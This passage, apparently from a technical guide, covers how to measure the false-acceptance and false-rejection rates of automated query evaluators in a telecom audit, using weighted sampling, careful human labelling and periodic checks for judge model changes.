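Pooling the 200 labels without weighting gives a FAR of 5 in 75, or 7%, and an FRR of 24%. Scaling each group up to its true size gives a FAR of 45 in 115, or 39%, and an FRR of 3%. The unweighted figures would make a lenient evaluator look much too strict. The weighted FAR is still uncertain because it rests on five wrongly accepted queries, and it could plausibly lie between about 20% and 60%. Most of the extra labelling should therefore go to accepted queries.

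Accepted queries also need regular spot checks after the system goes live. If people review only the queries that judges disagree on, they never see the wrong queries that every judge accepts.

The labels also need to be made carefully. In the telecom audit, two researchers labelled the 200 further queries separately and disagreed on seven before discussing them (kappa = 0.87). Reviewers should label each query before seeing the evaluator's verdict, since a plausible explanation could sway them as it sways models. They also need to know the company's codes, units and conventions, or they will have to guess at the same facts as the evaluator.

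A small labelled set can also help a team choose how to combine its judges. Hossain and colleagues used 100 labelled examples per dataset to choose between majority voting and more elaborate rules. This procedure selected majority voting on all eight datasets of factual claims they tried.

The telecom team labels a new sample whenever the schema or a judge's model changes, rather than on a fixed schedule. Some providers do not offer dated versions of their models, so a judge can change without notice. Regularly rerunning the judge on a few queries with known labels would help detect such changes.
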